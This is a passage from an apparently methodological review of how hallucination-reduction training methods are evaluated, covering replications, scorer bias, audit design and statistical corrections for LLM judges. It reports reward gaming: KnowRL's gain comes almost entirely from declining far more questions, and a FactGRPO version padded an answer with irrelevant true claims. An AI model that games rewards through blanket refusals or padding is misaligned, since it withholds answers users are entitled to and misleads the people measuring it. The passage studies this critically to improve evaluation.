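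KnowRL's 20-point improvement comes entirely from additional refusals. The percentages imply that the model gave five correct answers out of 300 both before and after training, but after training it gave 61 fewer wrong answers and declined 61 more questions. Ren and colleagues' tests of the reward suggest that checking the reasoning contributed little to this. With a reward for format alone, the model answered 74.0% of questions wrongly. Adding the fact-checking reward raised this to 80.7%, adding the final-answer reward instead lowered it to 60.7%, and adding both lowered it to 57.7%.

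### Repeating the original experiments

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method's own experiment. This was difficult because Lin and colleagues had not released FLAME's code, and KnowRL's released settings used a learning rate ten times higher than the one reported in its paper. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about such discrepancies, but only the FAITH group had replied by the time they published.

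| Experiment | Published result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: F1@100 on Llama-3-8B, using the released model | +7.3 points | +2.7 points |
| FactAlign: F1@100 on Gemma-2B, retrained | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL: accuracy on answered SimpleQA questions, using the released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
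| FactGRPO: biography precision, retrained | +21.2 points | +1.1 points |
| FactGRPO: precision on factual instructions (Alpaca-Fact), retrained | +19.5 points | +2.8 points |
| FAITH: precision gain from the PPO stage, retrained | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Several of the repeats omitted part of the original setup. The FactAlign model was retrained without the general chat data in the original mix, and Huang and Chen had found no gain without that data. FLAME's lower win rate may partly reflect a newer judge and substitute reward models. The FactAlign gain on Llama-3-8B is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2 points, and the trained model made fewer unsupported claims and slightly more supported ones. That makes it one of the more convincing results here, though the gain is smaller than Huang and Chen reported.

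KnowRL's accuracy on answered questions nearly tripled in the repeat, but the counts, calculated from the published percentages for 500 questions, don't support the conclusion that its result holds up best.

| | Original model | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Answered | 449 | 35 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 2.00% | 5.71% |
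| Right, as a share of all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The model went from nine correct answers to two, but its reported accuracy rose because refusals do not count in the denominator. This increase isn't good evidence that the model learned which questions it could answer. A model that declined 465 questions at random and stayed 2% accurate on the other 35 would get at least two right about 15% of the time.

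The reward explains why a model might decline to answer. Leaving aside the parts for format and reasoning, a model that answers correctly with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-(1-p)$, or $3p-1$, if it answers and 1 if it declines. Declining has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below two thirds, and this model was right 2% of the time. Wrong answers still fell from 440 to 33, which may be worth having where a false answer does harm. A paper should report this as a gain from abstention, alongside the seven correct answers lost.

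Even the abstention rate varies widely for the same method. Ren and colleagues found a refusal rate of 41% in their own test, but the released model declined 93% of questions in the repeat. When Amatya and colleagues retrained the model with the paper's settings, it declined about 0.2% of the time during training. When they used the released learning rate or skipped the initial round of SFT, it ended up declining almost everything.

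### One base model and one set of scorers

To compare the methods directly, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five. They used low-rank adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights and leave the original weights fixed. Each model then answered the first 1,000 questions in SimpleQA, all 817 in TruthfulQA, 495 biography prompts and 253 factual instructions from Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers against references, and VeriScore scored the long ones.

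The common evaluation compared each method with the untrained model on the same questions. For short answers, it used McNemar's test, which is based on the questions that only one of the two models got right. For long answers, it resampled the prompts 10,000 times to estimate how much the difference varied. It also adjusted for the number of comparisons, since testing many methods on many measures will produce some differences by chance.

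The next table gives the short-answer results. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and refusals.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Declined | Wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 10.8% | 46.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 11.1% | 45.4% |
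| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |

No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model. Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean less hallucination. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO has the highest accuracy but gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy is 18 points lower, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it declines more often. FLAME reduces wrong answers on SimpleQA by almost four points but also reduces correct answers by two in 1,000, so a researcher who mainly wanted to prevent false answers might consider it a modest success.

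For the long answers, Amatya and colleagues calculated precision twice. The second time, a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt, so they no longer earned credit. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography precision, relevant claims only | Biography F1@20, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact precision |
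|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 0.291* | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342* | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 0.036* | 10.1%* |

Only two of the differences from the untrained model were significant gains. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, but its biographies average three words, so they contain little that could be wrong. FAITH was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions, and it kept that style when asked for a biography. The other is FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims, which rose by 0.017, much less than the 21-point gain in biography precision that Chen and colleagues published.

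A small scoring rule can also change a result a lot. On Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no claim that VeriScore could check, and Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out would raise FAITH's precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

### How much the missing gains prove

The common test is fair to the five trained models, but those models may not represent their methods well. FactGRPO was trained with 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Chen and colleagues also updated all the model's weights in the original, while this run trained only a small adapter.

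The short training can't explain everything. Chen and colleagues gained about ten points from SFT alone, both on biographies (see the opening table) and on Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 SFT examples, but precision hardly changed on biographies (35.1% to 35.3%) or Alpaca-Fact (61.8% to 61.6%). Something else must differ, perhaps how they fine-tuned the model or ran VeriScore. The untrained model also scored nine points higher on biographies in their experiment than in Chen and colleagues', although Amatya and colleagues used more biography prompts.

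In the common test, Amatya and colleagues left out the most important part of FLAME, training a model on its own answers. They reused answers that Llama-2 70B had written for the earlier experiment, so the smaller Llama 3.1 model learned from another model's knowledge, which FLAME was meant to avoid.

It is useful to check whether each model improved on its own training reward, because if it didn't, the experiment provides little evidence about whether that reward is a good one. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting some of the rewards for length. On their own rewards, FLAME scored lower than the untrained model and KnowRL scored about the same. FactAlign and FactGRPO both improved on theirs, but FactGRPO did so mainly because the other models didn't use the format its reward requires.

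Each method also had only one training run. A different random seed might have changed the results by a point or two, which is as large as most of the differences between FLAME, FactAlign and the untrained model. All five methods might do better with full fine-tuning, a larger model or more training. Even for the models tested, a nonsignificant result cannot rule out a small gain.

The common test therefore makes the five methods' published gains look less dependable, because none of them held when the base model, training budget and scorer all changed at once. It doesn't establish that the methods fail. The tests of released models are stronger evidence on particular claims, because the original researchers trained those models. Amatya and colleagues' training shortcuts therefore cannot explain KnowRL's fall from nine correct answers to two.

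### Changing the scorer while keeping the answers

Amatya and colleagues then kept the models' answers the same and changed the scoring method. Several of these changes moved the scores by more than the gap between the untrained model and most of the trained ones.

| Change | Untrained model's score | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o replaced by gpt-oss-120b as judge (TruthfulQA) | 41.6% → 46.6% | FactAlign's lead falls from 1.9 points to 0.3 |
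| Web search replaced by the subject's Wikipedia article (biographies) | 35.1% → 14.0% | FLAME and FactGRPO move from below the untrained model to above it |
| Irrelevant claims removed (biographies) | 35.1% → 28.3% | FactGRPO goes from 0.9 points behind to 1.8 ahead |
| K raised from 5 to 29 in F1@K (biographies) | 0.442 → 0.331 | The order stays the same |

The open model gpt-oss-120b labeled as many as a third of the TruthfulQA answers differently from the other judge. No model's accuracy moved by more than about six points, so many of these differences must have offset one another. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained, so they probably do not depend on the choice of judge, but small leads such as FactAlign's easily could. Both judges are OpenAI models, and a judge from another company might change more labels.

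In the Wikipedia test, the same model labelled the same biography claims using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of search results. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported. If the web labels were right, this version of the checker would have a false alarm rate of about 60%.

When claims were checked against Wikipedia instead of through web search, FLAME and FactGRPO overtook the untrained model, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. If the false alarm rate had been the same for every model, the differences between models would have shrunk but their order would not have changed. Without any error in arithmetic, a paper that used Wikipedia could report that FactGRPO improves biographies, and a paper that used web search could report that it does not. Training may have led FactGRPO to choose facts that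 an encyclopedia article is likely to contain, or web search may have passed more of the untrained model's false claims.

**Relevance.** For each method that wrote full answers, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one true but irrelevant claim. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, an early version of FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward and zero on the relevance part.

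Applying a relevance filter cost FactGRPO more points than the untrained model on Alpaca-Fact (15.3 against 12.7) but fewer on biographies (4.1 against 6.8), which is how FactGRPO came out ahead on biographies. A researcher could not have predicted this from the reward alone. FactGRPO is rewarded for making the claims that the filter removes, so one might expect it to lose the most on both tasks.

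The recall target, K, usually depends on which models are being compared, so adding one can change every other model's score. For biographies, including FAITH, whose answers are very short, can lower K to 5, while scoring a model that writes long answers by itself can raise it to 29. Amatya and colleagues fixed K at 20 for biographies. When they tried 23, the value they would have got by including the final version of FactGRPO, that method's small gain was no longer significant.

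VeriScore's output also varies between runs with the same setup. In two runs on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time.

### What the human audit can and cannot settle

Two of the researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's labels by hand, 50 from each of the six models. They worked separately and did not see the automatic labels. They judged whether the search results supported each claim, without using their own knowledge or searching further. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50). On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same label 84% of the time.

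VeriScore's "supported" label was much more reliable than its "unsupported" label. The annotators accepted 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted, but they also found support for 35% of the claims it rejected.

To convert these two percentages into a miss rate and a false alarm rate, we need to know how many claims VeriScore accepts, because the percentages group claims by VeriScore's label and not by whether they are true. Suppose the percentages apply to 1,000 claims from the untrained model's biographies, where precision was 35.1%.

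| | Supported according to people | Unsupported according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepts | 340 | 11 | 351 |
| VeriScore rejects | 227 | 422 | 649 |
| Total | 567 | 433 | 1,000 |

VeriScore would have a miss rate of about 2% (11/433) but a false alarm rate of 40% (227/567). The model's precision would be closer to 57% than to 35%. Youden's J would be about 0.57, so a true ten-point gain would appear as less than six points. This is another reason a real improvement might not reach significance.

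These figures are rough. They leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest. The researchers also chose a sample with similar numbers of relevant and irrelevant claims, unlike the full set of answers. The annotators saw only the evidence that the search had found, so the audit tests how well VeriScore judges claims against that evidence. It can't detect errors that come from the search, such as when the search finds nothing for a true claim or finds an unreliable page that supports a false one.

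In the same audit, the annotators agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The filter evidently removes many relevant claims, so it lowers precision more than it should.

To support a comparison of training methods, an audit also needs to show whether VeriScore makes these mistakes equally often for every method. The published results don't show this because they combine all six models. Judging from the percentages, the annotators agreed on about 80 of the claims VeriScore had rejected, or roughly 13 per model. With so few claims, a figure of 65% for any one model would be uncertain by about 26 points in either direction.

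If 57% of claims are actually supported, a false alarm rate ten points higher for one model lowers its measured precision by almost six points. FactGRPO and the untrained model were less than one point apart on biographies, so a much smaller difference in false alarm rates would matter. Amatya and colleagues used one scorer for every method, which removed the differences in questions, evidence and scoring rules that had made the original results impossible to compare. The scorer could still have been stricter with one method than with another, and 50 audited claims per model are too few to tell.

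## Auditing the scorer on each method and correcting the result

Checking whether a scorer treats two training methods alike requires labeling a sample of each method's output by a more trustworthy means and comparing those labels with the scorer's. Researchers can also use this sample, called the audit set, to correct the measured rates, but correcting them with the wrong audit set can be worse than leaving them uncorrected.

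There is some evidence that training a model changes how well scorers work on it. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each counted the hallucinations in captions written by several models. When both judges had a reference to compare with, their counts correlated at 0.65 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, but less for models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to subtler errors left after reinforcement learning. Correlations also tend to fall when captions differ less in their number of errors, so the drop doesn't prove that either judge got worse. Still, anyone who had checked the judges only on the fine-tuned model would have overestimated their agreement on the others.

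### Designing the audit

A researcher should draw prompts at random from the test set and collect every method's answer to each one, so that hard questions affect all the methods equally. The audit should cover a few claims from each of many answers, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. For example, five claims from each of 60 biographies give more information than 25 from each of 12. If the study averages precision over answers, the audit has to give each answer equal weight too. Annotators then label the claims under the protocol given earlier, without seeing the scorer's verdicts.

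An audit of difficult cases is useful for finding failures but gives misleading error rates. Crayton audited 550 responses, deliberately including many difficult ones, and the scorer's F1 was 0.669. In the balanced audit of 288 responses described earlier, it was 0.916. For the neutral prompt, 67% of the scorer's flags were correct according to the reference labels in the difficult sample, compared with 96% in the balanced one.

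The audit labels also have to measure the same thing as the scorer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers meant to rely on a set of passages. The researchers had tried to induce a particular false claim, and at first counted a flag as a false alarm if the answer avoided that claim. People then reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. The judge had caught a different error in 22 cases, the original label was wrong in two, and one was unclear. If one training method produced more of these other errors, the judge would wrongly appear to raise more false alarms on it.

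In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that a similar mismatch reversed a comparison. On customer-service tasks for a shop, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's when measured by the final state of the shop's database. GPT-6 Sol, which judged the conversations instead, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. In almost a third of the Claude conversations that it rejected but that were successful by the database measure, it cited a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the database check doesn't cover. Whether the judge or the database was right depends on what the comparison is supposed to measure, and researchers should decide that before labeling begins.

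*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in the audit labels distort the scorer's estimated error rates. Suppose that 30% of claims are hallucinated, and that a scorer misses 20% of them and flags 5% of sound claims. If annotators miss 10% of the hallucinations, independently of the scorer, the estimated false alarm rate will be 8.1% instead of 5%, because some correct flags will be counted as false alarms. A researcher who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for this if annotators and scorer err independently, which is doubtful when the same confident wording misleads both.

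### Two ways to correct a measured rate

In an earlier example, the true hallucination rate was 30% both before and after training, but the scorer's miss rate doubled. Auditing 400 claims from each version would, on average, produce these counts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, and the scorer flags it | 96 | 72 |
| Hallucinated, but the scorer passes it | 24 | 48 |
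| Sound, but the scorer flags it | 14 | 14 |
| Sound, and the scorer passes it | 266 | 266 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 27.5% | 21.5% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the measured-rate identity for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With $m$ for the measured rate, $a$ for the false alarm rate and $b$ for the miss rate, the corrected rate is

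$$\hat{p}_{\text{RG}} = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b}$$

Using each version's own error rates gives the right answer both times:

$$\frac{0.275-0.05}{0.75}=30\%, \qquad \frac{0.215-0.05}{0.55}=30\%$$

If the researcher instead pools the two audits and uses a single miss rate of 30%, the corrected rates are 34.6% and 25.4%. The false gain grows from 6 points before the correction to 9.2 points after it.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes a different approach. It doesn't estimate miss and false alarm rates, but measures the scorer's average error directly and subtracts it. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the audit finds that claim $i$ is hallucinated and 0 if not, let $s_i$ be the scorer's label for the same claim, and let $n$ be the number of audited claims. Then

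$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}} = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i)$$

Before training, the scorer flags 110 of the 400 audited claims and the audit finds 120 hallucinations, so PPI adds 2.5 points to the scorer's rate of 27.5%, giving 30%. After training, the scorer flags 86 and the audit again finds 120, so PPI adds 8.5 points to 21.5%, which also gives 30%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the scorer. Writing $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{s}$ for the average labels in the audit set, the estimate is

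$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m-\bar{s})$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives an estimate based only on the audit labels. The researcher chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor scorer has little influence on it.

The next table shows the conclusion each approach would give about the gain in the example. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the scorer has labelled a very large number of claims, that the two audits are independent of each other, and that the claims within each audit are independent too.

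| Approach | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.0 points | Very narrow, around 6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 9.2 | 8.4 to 10.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | −6.9 to 6.9 |
| Audit labels alone | 0 | −6.4 to 6.4 |
| PPI | 0 | −4.8 to 4.8 |
| PPI++ | 0 | −4.6 to 4.6 |

The two wrong answers have the narrowest intervals. With 2,000 claims per version, an ordinary significance test on the scorer's labels would give a p-value of about 0.00001 for a gain that does not exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns never to run such tests on raw judge scores. In one demonstration, even a judge with "substantial agreement" with people produced a highly significant difference that was entirely false.

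The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates in the audit set as on the claims being corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows in simulations that this correction stays unbiased when the audit set contains a different share of hallucinations, while PPI does not. PPI needs no assumption about error rates, but it assumes that the audited claims are a random sample of the claims being corrected. A researcher can ensure this by sampling the audit set at random from each method's own output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this condition PPI is also more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. PPI++ with a separate random audit of each method is therefore the better default for comparing training methods. An audit that includes extra flagged claims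 biases both corrections unless the researcher weights the claims to compensate.

### Why borrowed error rates fail

Measuring a scorer's error rates on one model and reusing them for the next saves the expense of labelling every new model. If two models share the same estimates of $a$ and $b$, the Rogan–Gladen correction only divides the measured difference between them by Youden's J. This restores a true difference that the scorer has shrunk, but it also enlarges any false one.

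Fiedler tested this on the biology questions described earlier, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but both judges ranked it lower. The audit set was a third of the 717 questions. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Approach | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
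| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate audits | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

With Mistral Large, applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma as well more than doubled the error in the result. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the judges were so inaccurate on Gemma's answers that the intervals are useless. PPI++ found the right direction but not the right size of the difference, probably because it relies mostly on the audited questions when the judges are this weak, and Gemma may have done unusually well on those by chance.

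Checking for equal judge quality doesn't make it safe to share error rates. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and the difference in J could have been chance, but shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge (interval 3.0 to 15.6). PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

Li tested the same shortcut on 35 successive versions of a coding agent, which is closer to comparing a model before and after training. Most of the versions differed in the language model they used. Each version tried to fix 250 software problems, and the software's tests determined whether a fix worked. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) received only the problem and the proposed fix.

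The judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed fixes for the same problems from the weaker half. One update to an agent lowered its true success rate by 0.4 points, yet GPT-5 mini measured a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol a gain of 9.6. Over 20 upgrades chosen in advance, the judges' average error in measuring the change was 3.8 points. When Li corrected each new version's score with the old version's error rates, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and the error increased in 59 of 60 cases.

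Noise explains part of this. In simulations of judges with equal error rates for every agent, the correction also increased the error, but by a factor of 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. Software tests can be wrong about whether a fix works, and results on code may not carry over to prose. But if a better model's remaining hallucinations are also harder to spot, error rates measured before training are least likely to still apply when the training has worked.

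### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on how large a difference in error rates the researcher needs to detect. With an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of relevant claims per method is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

For a miss rate, the relevant claims are the hallucinated ones, and for a false alarm rate, they are the sound ones, so the last two columns give the total number of claims to label for each method.

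| Difference to detect | Relevant claims per method | Total if 30% are hallucinated | Total if 10% are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, 20% and 40% | 80 | 260 | 780 |
| Miss rate, 20% and 30% | 290 | 970 | 2,900 |
| False alarm rate, 5% and 15% | 140 | 200 | 150 |
| False alarm rate, 5% and 10% | 430 | 620 | 480 |

These are minimums because claims from the same answer are not independent. Crayton reached similar figures, with about 290 sound responses per condition needed to detect a ten-point difference in false alarm rates, and 20 needed to detect a difference as large as the one in the balanced audit (2.6% versus 33.3%).

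A researcher can label the same cases for both methods and put an interval directly on the difference, which is usually more efficient than proving that the error rates are equal. Crayton's audit did this for four prompts on 300 matched cases, with two models labelling every response, for 2,400 ratings. Even the remaining 2.3-point effect of a confident prompt would have disappeared if seven of the 600 reference labels had been changed.

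When comparing training methods, the researcher can calculate an interval for the gain with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing prompts from the sample with replacement and recalculating the gain each time. Each draw should keep together all the methods' answers to a prompt and all the audited claims from those answers.

A correction can be too imprecise to use. In another of Crayton's comparisons, the scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points between two prompts. Correcting it with error rates estimated from 48 responses per prompt gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Directly labelling the 300 matched cases gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

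*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval for one model's Rogan–Gladen-corrected score under ten points. A comparison of two such models, with 200 labels each, would have an interval about 14 points wide. The paper also shows when corrected judge scores are more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. Even with unlimited judge scores, a judge with equal miss and false alarm rates needs a J of at least 0.71, or at least about 0.74 when the hallucination rate is 30%. VeriScore's J was around 0.5 in the tests described earlier, and the FACTS Grounding judges averaged less, so labels alone would probably have been better. None of seven judges tested on human preference votes met the condition either.

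PPI++ does not have this drawback in large samples, because it can use the trusted labels alone. How much labeling it saves depends on the squared correlation between the scorer's labels and the trusted ones. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth including if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the worked example, the squared correlation falls from 0.59 before training to 0.38 after.

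Adding a judge helps less when comparing two versions of a model, because both mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Li found that a judge narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions only from 14.9 points to 14.2 with 80 audited problems. Very small audits also make the intervals too narrow. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference in 89.5% of simulated audits with 20 problems, and in 94.4% with 160. Li treats 40 problems as a rough minimum.

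Even perfect labels cannot detect a small gain with few prompts. Suppose each answer to a short question is simply right or wrong, and let $d$ be the share of questions on which the two versions' outcomes differ. To detect a true gain $\Delta$ with the same 80% chance, the number of questions to label for both versions is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\Delta^2)(1-\rho^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences that the judge measures and the true ones. If outcomes differ on a quarter of questions, detecting a five-point gain takes 778 questions without a judge and 613 with a judge whose $\rho$ is 0.46.

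Researchers should abandon a correction when the interval for either method's J comes close to zero, or when the corrected interval is so wide that it includes both no gain and the whole measured gain. They can then report the audit labels alone, label more claims or find a better scorer. If none of these is possible, they should report that the results don't show whether training helped.

### What agreement between two judges is worth

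Many researchers who have no human labels instead repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured how much this helps. They had five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose the better answer in each of 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots. Users had already voted on these pairs.

The ranking of the chatbots depended heavily on the judge. Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 is the average for unrelated rankings. Human votes showed a clear winner in 23 of the pairings between chatbots. The table shows how often three of the judges reached a statistically clear conclusion about those pairings, and how often that conclusion matched the voters'.

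| Judge | Clear conclusions, out of 23 | Matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring a second judge to agree removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left a conclusion for only about a third of the pairings. It didn't improve on Haiku or Flash-Lite, which were both wrong about the same pairing. Without the human votes, no one could have known which of these situations applied. The experiment shows that comparing judges from different companies can expose a bad one, but their agreement doesn't prove that the conclusion is right. It doesn't show how often two judges will agree on a false drop in hallucination, because the voters expressed preferences and did not check facts, and because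 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.

### Reporting a gain

1. State which sense of hallucination applies, which scorer and version produced the labels, and whether the rates are raw or corrected.
2. Include the list of models behind the training feedback and the scorer, with any links between them.
3. Describe the audit: how the researchers chose the prompts and claims, how many they labelled for each method, who labelled them, and what the labellers could see.
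4. For each method, publish the four counts from the audit (hallucinated or sound, flagged or passed). Readers can then calculate both error rates and J for themselves.
5. Give the raw gain, the gain from audit labels alone and the corrected gain side by side. Put an interval on each, name the correction, and use a separate audit for each method.
6. Say how many times each method was trained. An interval based on prompts does not cover the differences between training runs.
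7. Report abstentions and supported claims per prompt next to the gain.
8. Decide before seeing the results what size of gain matters and what result would count as failure.

### Reading someone else's gain

If a paper has no audit, a reader can still work out how large a difference in scorer errors would explain the result. The necessary rise in the miss rate is the gain divided by the hallucination rate, and the necessary fall in the false alarm rate is the gain divided by one minus the hallucination rate. At a true rate of 30%, a rise of 20 points in misses or a fall of about nine points in false alarms could produce a six-point gain with no real improvement. A change of that size is possible, since human evaluators' miss rate rose by over 20 points after the model was trained in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. A 30-point gain would need a much less plausible difference.

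A paper that gives only an overall agreement rate or F1 has effectively not audited the comparison. If a paper corrects its results with error rates from another model, the raw result is worth checking too, and neither can be trusted when J is low. If a paper audits each method separately, the questions are whether the interval for the corrected gain excludes zero and whether its lower end is large enough to matter.

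When two judges have scored the same answers, their results can be read as follows.

| What the judges measure | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| Similar gains | Training probably helped, unless the judges share a blind spot or one of them is related to the training feedback |
| Gains of different sizes | The direction is more certain than the size. The judge with the lower J may simply have shrunk the gain more |
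| A gain from one judge and none from the other | The gain is unproven. The second judge may be too weak to detect it, or the first may be lenient with the trained model |
| Clear results in opposite directions | At least one judge makes mistakes at different rates on the two models, so neither result is safe without trusted labels |

When two judges measure different gains, people should first label a random sample, from each method, of the claims that the judges label differently, because those claims account for the entire difference. They should also label some of the claims on which the judges agree, because both judges may have missed the same hallucinations. Averaging the two results or choosing the judge with the better reputation does not resolve the disagreement.
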